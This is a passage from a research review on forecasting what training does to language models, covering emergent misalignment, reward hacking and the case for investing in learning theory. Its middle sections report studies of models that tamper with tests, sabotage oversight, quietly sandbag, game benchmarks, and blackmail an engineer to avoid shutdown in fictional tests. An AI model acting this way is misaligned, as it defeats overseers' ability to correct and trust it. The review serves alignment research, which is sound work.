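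After RL, Cheng and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model used fewer strategies but did not collapse onto one, a milder form of the narrowing that Zhao and colleagues observed.

### What clean tasks leave out

The arithmetic model of Zhang and colleagues had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and was trained only on arithmetic stories. Its pretraining text consisted of questions with worked solutions, so the researchers skipped SFT. Their pretraining therefore resembles SFT from random weights more than pretraining on web text. The model also had few other abilities to lose, so they could not have observed side effects like the drop in Qwen's accuracy on refusals after RL on mathematics.

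Synthetic tasks also allow exact checking, which developers rarely have. Zhang and colleagues used their parser to reward correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers, which raised Pass@1 on the harder problems by 4–5%. The parser works because every solution follows a fixed pattern of definitions. For ordinary reasoning, a developer would need a learned judge, and the policy could exploit its mistakes. Studying whether a pretraining mixture leads to misalignment is harder still, because no program can score misalignment exactly.

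Small experiments can also mislead when the baseline is poorly tuned. Earlier work had reported that models learn language better if they first train on synthetic data such as cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity with the original weight initialization. A different initialization improved both models but helped the baseline more, which closed the gap. At equal compute, none of the four kinds of synthetic data tested did better than training on ordinary text from the start.

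### Forecasts scored on later runs

The checks above mostly compare a small result with a large one after both are known. A stronger test is to make a prediction from the small system, then check the prediction on a run that resembles production. The best example is in the *Physics of Language Models* series, though it covers only pretraining.

*Physics of Language Models, Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared architectures on synthetic tasks using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. It introduced *Canon layers*, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of the three preceding tokens. These layers improved both Transformers and linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. With Canon layers, a simple linear model, GLA, matched a more elaborate one, Gated DeltaNet. In runs on 100 billion tokens of real text, most of these differences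 were too small to detect.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of real text. Transformers with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average in all eight matched comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, they reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU with about 30% fewer tokens. The table gives the lead of an improved Gated DeltaNet over an improved GLA, in points on an average of 13 benchmarks:

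| Parameters | Lead without extra Canon layers | Lead with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 billion | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The lead shrank at every size, as forecast. At 8 billion parameters the drop was too small to mean much by itself, but the two models' training losses also became nearly identical. The small experiments predicted which design would do better, but not by how much. Allen-Zhu could not check one forecast, about questions that require combining two facts from the prompt, because no model at any size did reliably better than guessing. All the tests took place before SFT or RL.

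For RL, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before training starts: how often the model already produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each step separately. Qu tested this on three small open models with two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the digits and one that adds 3 to the first digit. The problems required sequences of two to four operations. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded before and after RL:

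| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| the same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| rotation only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

Skill at the separate steps poorly predicted whether RL would help. All three models in the first row performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from RL. All three in the last row improved, although they could barely perform the addition by itself. A simpler rule is to predict that RL will work if the model solves at least one test problem when given 64 attempts at each. This rule gives the right answer for 17 of the 18 combinations of model and training that Qu tried.

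The exception is Gemma in the first row. Before RL, it had solved none of the test problems, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once. Measuring success on the training problems would have revealed this, but since that change to the rule came after the result, the revised rule needs a new test.

A convincing forecast for the whole pipeline would combine the two approaches. Researchers would fix the prediction, the measure and the cutoff before the large run, publish the misses, and compare the forecast with a simple rule like the one above. The exposure experiment is a good candidate because its two readings give very different predictions. A topic with 1 billion tokens in a 15-trillion-token run falls far short if a skill needs 1% of pretraining before RL can extend it, but has ten times what it needs if the threshold is 100 million tokens.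 Running the same RL on several such topics, in a model whose pretraining data are public, would show which reading is closer to correct.

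## Predicting dispositions instead of loss

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. Examples are honesty and readiness to help with crimes. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss can give no information about which dispositions the model will have.

Suppose two models make the same predictions except on a fraction f of tokens, where one of them loses an extra c nats per token. Their average losses then differ by

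$$\Delta L = f\,c .$$

If f is one in a million and c is 5, the difference is 0.000005 nats. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, about 0.02% more compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by that much. But on the affected tokens, a change of 5 nats is enough to lower a probability from 0.9 to 0.006. If answers are 500 tokens long and the tendency shows on one token in each affected answer, it appears in one answer out of 2,000. At ten million answers a day, a service would show it in 5,000 of them.

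The loss also gives no weight to situations missing from the text used to measure it.

### Insecure code and its side effects

The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming people or taking over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

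*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widely the behaviour spread.

Nobody had forecast this result. Betley and colleagues found it by questioning the finished model. The fine-tuning loss could not have revealed it, because it measured only how well the model predicted insecure code. Ren and Sutherland's formula could have predicted it only if someone had thought to track answers about world domination.

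*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of eight other areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

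The effect is less consistent than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on other data. Turner and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice, and it gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

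### The same effect after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. It became misaligned in several of the areas they tried. A reward is a single number that carries far less information than a written answer, and the model had to generate the bad answers itself. This suggests that it could already represent the general behaviour before this training.

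Few developers would reward bad advice on purpose, but many accidentally reinforce *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to do this in production coding environments also became misaligned more broadly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that filtering out the episodes with hacking did not remove the downstream misalignment.

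Wang and colleagues saw a different pattern when they trained a model to hack real coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Even an accurate forecast of the main score could have failed to reveal these changes.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the general lesson, "give harmful answers", is easier to learn than the narrow one, "give harmful answers about medicine". Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the general solution reaches a low loss with a smaller change to the weights and is more stable when the weights are disturbed.

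A two-weight linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose every request for advice activates a shared feature of size 2, and medical requests also activate a medical feature of size 1. Training has to raise the score of a harmful answer to medical requests by m, so the changes in the two weights must satisfy

$$2w_{\text{shared}} + w_{\text{medical}} = m .$$

Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest such change, which is 0.4m for the shared weight and 0.2m for the medical one. This raises the score of a harmful answer to a finance request by 0.8m. The strictly narrow solution changes only the medical weight and needs a change 2.2 times as large.

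This account predicts that misalignment will spread unless something in training holds it back. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. They found no run that combined a similar or lower training loss with much better behaviour elsewhere. But to predict how far misalignment will spread in a particular model, we would need to know the sizes of the shared and specific features in advance.

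Wang and colleagues looked for such features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many components, each active only occasionally. They compared 2.1 million components before and after fine-tuning, then added or subtracted the most promising ones to test their effect on the model's behaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They argue that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones who would give them.

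*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of one million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination. A weakened helpful character also seems to contribute to misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, restoring one assistant-like feature brought the misalignment score below 1%.

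*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code respond quite differently from base models playing toxic characters, which is some evidence that this training does not simply change a model's character.

The persona account does offer an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, this measurement requires an already fine-tuned model. The feature also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but the researchers had selected it using many of the same models, so this was not an independent test.

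Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain the spread by the way networks store features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If fine-tuning moves the internal activity by an amount α along a feature with unit direction d, another feature with unit direction d′ changes by

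$$\alpha\,(d\cdot d').$$

If two features have an overlap of 0.2, strengthening the intended one by 10 units also strengthens the other by 2. In models from three families, features linked to the harmful training data were closer to the features for harmful behaviour than features linked to other data were.

Developers can use this explanation to filter data before training. Minegishi and colleagues reduced misalignment by 34.5% by removing the training examples closest to toxic features. This worked much better than removing examples at random, and better than removing the ones a language model chose. But about two thirds of the misalignment remained, and the method ranks examples without predicting how often the trained model will be misaligned.

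### What the data predict

The explanations so far concern what happens inside the model, but Askin and colleagues asked which properties of the training data determine where misalignment spreads. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on bad answers and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more between topics with the same task than between tasks with the same topic. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

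To control pretraining as well, the researchers built a small artificial pipeline. They arbitrarily labeled one of each problem's two acceptable answers misaligned, so a program could score misalignment exactly. They pretrained a small model on a mixture of both answers, trained it to give the aligned one, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one combination of topic and task. As they raised the misaligned share of pretraining answers from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other topics rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

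Larger models have not shown the same benefit from better pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets, even the model pretrained on extra examples of good behaviour. The experiments may be compatible, because Tice and colleagues changed what the model read about AI, while Askin and colleagues changed how often it saw each answer to the task.

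Training on data that look harmless can also make a model misaligned. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. Askin and colleagues had students write their own answers while a misaligned teacher only scored the probability of each token. With everyday prompts, the students' misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 67.2% on average, and with mathematics problems it rose to 24.5%. The teacher largely determined which tasks were affected, and the data determined how strongly. This effect could not be predicted by a theory based only on the text of the training examples.

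### Attempts at a forecast

Within a single fine-tuning setup, training loss predicts behaviour better than the opening example might suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose roughly logarithmically as the loss on the bad data fell. The score on the training task is less informative. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the open models that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning came before any detectable misalignment. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Two models almost equally good at writing insecure code can therefore differ about fourfold in misalignment.

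Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training early to avoid misalignment. In five of seven cases, they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the task performance. But they chose each stopping point after measuring misalignment throughout the run, so their method detects misalignment rather than predicting it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions would get the worst answers from a model after fine-tuning. They used a linear regression on the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning, which explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. They had to fit the regression to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it cannot help a developer who has not yet run the fine-tuning.

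A language model can also learn to make the forecast. In one project, researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on bad advice in each of 100 areas and recorded how the copies answered questions in other areas. They gave a predictor a few examples from one area and trained it to answer questions from another as the fine-tuned copy would. They trained the predictor on half of the areas and tested it on the other half.

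The 4-billion-parameter predictor estimated misalignment scores more accurately than an untrained model given the same examples in its prompt. It also beat two stronger baselines that used real results, one ignoring the area of the training data and the other ignoring the area of the question. A 0.5-billion-parameter predictor did worse than both of these baselines. The larger predictor's success is encouraging, but it had learned from 2,500 pairs of areas that already showed the general pattern. The researchers also wanted to test it on generalization that people would not have guessed, but they could not produce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

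### Training a production model

The most detailed evidence from a developer concerns Anthropic's Claude. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three tests, of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

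| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good choices and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with 28 times fewer tokens, even though in these examples the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. It also improved Claude's score on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit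 Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

They also trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs. This lowered the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

After the advice experiment, Kutasov and colleagues expected documents about Claude's principles to help, and the documents did help. But several other results surprised them, including the small effect of direct training and the benefit of adding unused tools to training conversations. They write that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict how the methods will work in new settings.

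OpenAI's results show how much those settings can matter. In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The AIs in the scenarios behaved well in one version and badly in another. The two resulting models differed as expected on questions close to the scenarios. On tests with realistic agents, their average scores did not differ significantly, and the model trained on bad behaviour did better on one test of concern for human welfare.

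The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the scenarios. Either difference could explain the contrast, and we currently have no theory for determining which one does.

Later experience at Anthropic has been mixed too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Testing the finished model can also miss problems that no one forecast. After Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

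### A target, a law and a prediction in advance

A quantitative theory of dispositions would first need something well defined to predict. A single misalignment rate is a poor target because models with the same rate can be misaligned in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows this for rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, comparing eight open models and 13 datasets under one procedure. Superficial features of the data can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but answer length explained most of the effect.

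Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by sampling. If none of n sampled answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A test with 720 answers can rule out only rates above about 0.4%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million answers.

Measuring probabilities avoids some of this sampling. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares how likely a model is to give a fixed harmful answer instead of a harmless one, before and after fine-tuning. For models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, the average shifts on ten held-out pairs were almost identical, at 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, but their misalignment rates in sampled answers differed more, at 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Scoring fixed answers takes little compute, but they may not be the answers a model would give.

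The theory would then need a law that connects the starting model, the data and the training method to this target. The transfer theorem of Cheng and colleagues has a suitable form, although they applied it only to reasoning strategies. With two kinds of answer, harmful and harmless, and one overlap c between the training prompts and a new prompt, it becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + c\,S ,$$

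where p₀ and p are the chances of a harmful answer to the new prompt before and after training, and S is the increase in log-odds on the training prompts. Suppose training raises the chance of a harmful answer from 0.01% to 99% on those prompts, and that the new prompt also starts at 0.01%:

| Overlap c | Chance of a harmful answer to the new prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 28% |
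| 0.8 | 86% |

A modest error in the overlap can change the prediction more than tenfold, so explaining half of the variation between questions would not be enough for a reliable forecast. The formula also suggests why misalignment may seem to appear late. With an overlap of 0.6, the model still gives harmful answers to the new prompt only about 2% of the time when it already gives them to half of the training prompts. Patterning, which runs a linear law in reverse, also needs a measurable property.

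Finally, the prediction has to come before the training run. The grid of eight models and 13 datasets would make a good first test. Researchers could fit a law to some of the 104 combinations, publish predictions for the rest, and compare them with a baseline that uses the average rate for each model and each dataset. Leaving every dataset of one kind, such as code, out of the fit would make the test harder.

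Such a test would still cover only effects that researchers already know to look for. To forecast something as unexpected as emergent misalignment was in 2025, they would have to predict before training how a model would answer a wide range of questions, including questions with no apparent connection to the training data.

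## Whether a predictive theory of training is a good investment for alignment

Nobody can yet reliably forecast a model's dispositions before training it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to invest more in theory or a sign that the money and people would do more good elsewhere, such as in testing finished models or restricting what they can do.

### The case for learning mechanics

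Simon and colleagues, who call their programme learning mechanics, argue that theories of single parts of training are already useful, though they do not promise a complete theory of language models soon. Their examples include scaling laws, muP, optimizers developed from theory, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said that developers used muP heavily around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it has since shaped how they think about scaling up. This is a supporter's account, but it fits the indirect evidence about closed models. Daniel Kunin, a co-author, explained the need for theory by comparing AI with bridge building. A civil engineer designs the bridge itself, but an AI developer designs a process that produces the model, which makes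 it much harder to know how a design choice will affect the result.

Simon and colleagues argue that learning mechanics would help safety partly by supporting *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside a trained network. They compare interpretability to biology, learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, and that only a few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature, depend on both assumptions. If either assumption fails for some dangerous features, a search could miss them without warning. A theory of how features form could establish when the assumptions hold.

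Simon and colleagues also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that people need a theory they can read if they are to oversee AI systems.

### The argument from data

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) made a separate argument, pointing out that developers align models using ordinary training methods with different data. For example, reinforcement learning with a mathematics checker teaches a model to reason, while reinforcement learning with human preferences teaches it to give answers that people like. On this view, alignment consists of choosing the right data, so it needs a science of how data affect a model.

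*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) adds that even perfect data may not be enough to produce the intended behaviour. Suppose the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss, but a simpler, misaligned behaviour comes close. Singular learning theory then predicts that a Bayesian learner with limited data can favour the misaligned one.

In the earlier example, with local learning coefficients of 10 and 50 and a loss gap of 0.01, the preference switched to the complex solution at about 43,000 samples. If the two solutions behave differently only in rare situations, the gap might be 0.0001 instead. The switch then comes where

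$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{50-10}{0.0001} = 400{,}000,$$

or at about 6.3 million samples. Data that specify the right behaviour in every situation can therefore still produce the wrong behaviour in rare ones.

This is a proof of concept, because gradient descent may not choose solutions the way a Bayesian learner does. Simplicity can also help. In the regression experiments of Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, small transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. Whether a preference for simple solutions is dangerous depends on whether the intended behaviour is the simple one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to be complex, with many exceptions and subtle distinctions.

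The claim that alignment is about choosing data is also too strong if "data" means only the text. In the Olmo 3 experiments, the same answers lowered average scores in SFT but raised them in DPO. With the same training examples, lowering GPT-4o's learning rate removed about three quarters of its emergent misalignment. A science of data would have to cover how the training algorithm uses the data.

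Hoogland defends the emphasis on data by noting that one architecture trained on different datasets gives very different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. But Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that this similarity depends heavily on how one measures it.

Reinforcement learning, where the data depends on the policy, is a larger gap. Hoogland left it out of the talk, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list it as a further challenge that any foundational approach must meet.

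### What the theory has delivered

Critics of learning mechanics say that it has produced little of practical use except rules for scaling hyperparameters, and that developers could have found those rules by fitting curves or using simple heuristic arguments. The record of muP gives them some support, because its derivation takes only a few lines and Zhou and colleagues got better results with a fitted learning rate. Theorists have mostly explained effects that were already known.

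The critics' other complaint, which matters more for alignment, is that learning mechanics describes averages over many weights or many runs and is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned. Even a completely successful theory could leave us unable to distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, so they want to combine it with interpretability. Its value for safety therefore depends on whether interpretability researchers can use it. Critics note that toy models of overlapping features have helped these researchers more, with far simpler mathematics, because those models led to sparse autoencoders.

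Some theorists reply that theory has struggled because it should have been studying the structure of real data. *No-free-lunch theorems* show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks, so neural networks must succeed because real data have some special structure. Nobody knows how to measure this structure well. For example, writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how to derive this from the loss functions for the three tasks.

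Critics answer that the same theorems require a learner with suitable biases, without which no amount of data is enough. Researchers also knew by 2016 that neural networks can fit random labels perfectly, so it was already clear that any theory explaining generalization had to consider the data. Above all, the failure of one kind of theory is no evidence that another kind will succeed, or that a useful explanation exists.

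Simon and colleagues want both a theory of data and a theory of how models learn from it. The best example so far, from Cagnetta and colleagues, supports this position. They predicted a scaling exponent from two statistics of text, but they also needed an assumption about how a model comes to use longer contexts. Their result is evidence against the criticism that such theory can only explain past results, though it predicts loss rather than behaviour.

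The understanding needed for safety may also be out of reach, in which case the effort would be better spent on policy and on safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this is plausible, but reply that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large models, so the open question is how much understanding researchers can gain.

### Who pursues it and what they want

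The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, includes learning theory in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. In *Learning Theory*, it asks for a small set of variables that summarize a training run and equations that predict where the run will end up. It hopes to forecast when a model is likely to start *scheming*, or which learning rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour, so that developers can step in before any harm occurs.

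Some of its questions are specific enough to fail:

- Which optimizers and architectures favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour?
- Is there an upper bound on how quickly further fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety constraints?
- Can researchers define a measurable sign that a model is hiding a goal, and predict the scale at which that sign will surge?
- If someone disturbs a run, for instance with corrupted data, will training recover?

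UK AISI also asks how theories of supervised learning could extend to reinforcement learning, a question on which it knew of no earlier work. The regret-based theory of Elliott and colleagues and the transfer theorem of Cheng and colleagues are early attempts to answer parts of it.

Hoogland and several researchers who co-wrote *You Are What You Eat* work at Timaeus, a research organization that concentrates on singular learning theory. Its researchers want to "read" a network's algorithms from the geometry of its loss and "write" new ones by changing the training data. Hoogland compares the writing to materials science, where a physicist can sometimes start from a material's desired properties and work back to a recipe. Patterning is the first version of this approach for neural networks, though its test on a reward model changed the data far more than the theory covers.

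Imbue has a different motive for wanting a public theory. It believes one would make deep learning systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolize. A funder worried about dangerous models spreading could see that as a drawback.

### Neglect and faster capabilities

Large developers already have teams that study how every training setting should change with scale, as Simon said in the Imbue interview. They have a strong commercial reason, because better settings produce a better model for the same money. Universities and research institutes also support research on the physics of learning. An extra theorist working on learning rates for pretraining would therefore mostly find things that someone else would soon have found anyway.

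Multi-stage training and dispositions get less attention, because companies can sell models without knowing how their safety training will generalize, and theorists can build careers studying networks trained in a single stage. The objection that the field is crowded is right about hyperparameters but much weaker for these topics.

A predictive theory of training could also advance capabilities. Simon and colleagues list better performance for a given amount of computation among the benefits of theory, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast will see that as a harm. Patterning has the same problem, since a method for choosing data that make a model honest could also be used to choose data that make it better at hacking.

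Supporters reply that understanding training helps safety more than it helps capabilities. This is plausible because the two get different feedback. A bad learning rate shows up in the loss within hours, so developers can improve capabilities by trial and error. A hidden goal may show up only after deployment, or never in a form anyone recognizes. Theory is worth more where trial and error works badly. But this argument supports only theory that predicts such hidden properties, and most existing theory predicts the loss. A funder who accepts the argument should choose projects by what they try to predict.

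### Whether it will arrive in time

Simon and colleagues expect the field to solve their ten open problems within the next decade, and note that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Alignment researchers may not have that much time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to confidently limit estimates of the risk even a few months ahead.

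Hoogland's favourite analogy, the steam engine, offers a reason to invest in theory, but it also suggests that practical safeguards should come first when time is short. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, Parliament set up a committee on steam engine safety, which recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It did so decades before thermodynamics explained how the engines worked. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that engineers eventually needed thermodynamics to keep more extreme engines safe.

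The analogy fails for the pressure test because a language model, unlike a boiler, may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Cotra makes the related point that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. If tests become less reliable as models improve, AI developers will need theory earlier than steam engineers did.

A slower pace of development would also help theorists. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. A longer slowdown would be useful to theorists only if they had research ready that could produce results before it ended. That favours narrow forecasts about a particular training stage over a general theory.

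### Whether AI systems will do it first

If AI systems will soon be better theorists than people, training human theorists now may be a waste. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory on its own, and that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can understand.

Their April 2026 prediction about AI working alone looks less secure now. METR's finding about the research threshold suggests that AI was already contributing substantially to research at Anthropic, though the finding isn't specific to theory. Outsiders can't easily judge how much AI was contributing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret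 that evidence.

Training theory is also well suited to automation. An AI system can propose a formula, train a few hundred small models and score the formula by its prediction errors, all without human involvement. Developers can use a formula for a loss or a learning rate without understanding it, as long as it keeps predicting new runs correctly.

Human understanding matters more for theories about dispositions. No score can confirm that a theory is right about behaviour that a model hides, so people have to judge the theory's reasoning. The AI system that produced that reasoning might be misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats *diffuse sandbagging*, in which a model quietly underperforms across many tasks, as one way that misalignment could cause a catastrophe. A subtly wrong theory of alignment would be a damaging result of such sandbagging. People who understand the subject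 well would be more likely to notice the error, which is a reason to train some theorists now even if AI systems do most of the later work.

### What theory would add to present safety cases

The best current arguments that frontier models are safe make little use of training theory. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training. That reason for reassurance disappears as models improve. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

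Anthropic's report does argue from training, but cautiously. It concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and still unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four claims support this conclusion:

| Basis for the claim | How likely is unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Tests of the finished models | unlikely |
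| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | somewhat unlikely |

The two claims based on training processes are the weaker ones, and a theory of training could strengthen them.

A simple calculation shows why that would be valuable. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a training process has produced a misaligned model. Suppose the tests catch a misaligned model with probability d and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the probability that it is misaligned is

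$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}.$$

| Before testing | After passing, if tests catch 90% | If they catch 50% | If they catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Better tests raise d, and a theory of training could justify a lower p. If models learn to recognize tests, d falls and passing them is only weak evidence of safety, so the argument for safety has to depend on a low p. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet justify a figure for p as precise as 2%.

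Anthropic also says its argument is limited because capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, experience with earlier models is a poor guide to the next one. A safety case would need a prediction of when such changes will happen in a real run. Singular learning theory describes them but cannot yet predict their timing.

### Results that would change minds

Much of this disagreement is about what theory will achieve, so experiments could narrow it. For each main point, the table gives a result that should shift a reasonable person's view in one direction or the other.

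| Point of disagreement | Would strengthen the case for investing | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Can theory do more than curve fitting? | A derived rule sets the learning rate for SFT or reinforcement learning on a new, larger model as well as a full search does | Fitted rules keep matching or beating derived ones |
| Is a theory of data the missing piece? | A similarity between two datasets, measured before training, predicts how training on one changes behaviour on the other, in several architectures | The same data regularly produce different dispositions when the architecture or optimizer changes |
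| Can theory reach dispositions? | Published forecasts of misalignment beat simple averages on new kinds of training data | Forecasts work only on data much like those used to fit them |
| Does it help safety more than capabilities? | Theory-guided data improve behaviour on held-out audits | Developers use the theory only to train more cheaply |
| Will AI systems do it first? | Teams of people and AI forecast unpublished training runs better than AI alone | AI alone does as well and explains its forecasts clearly enough for people to check |

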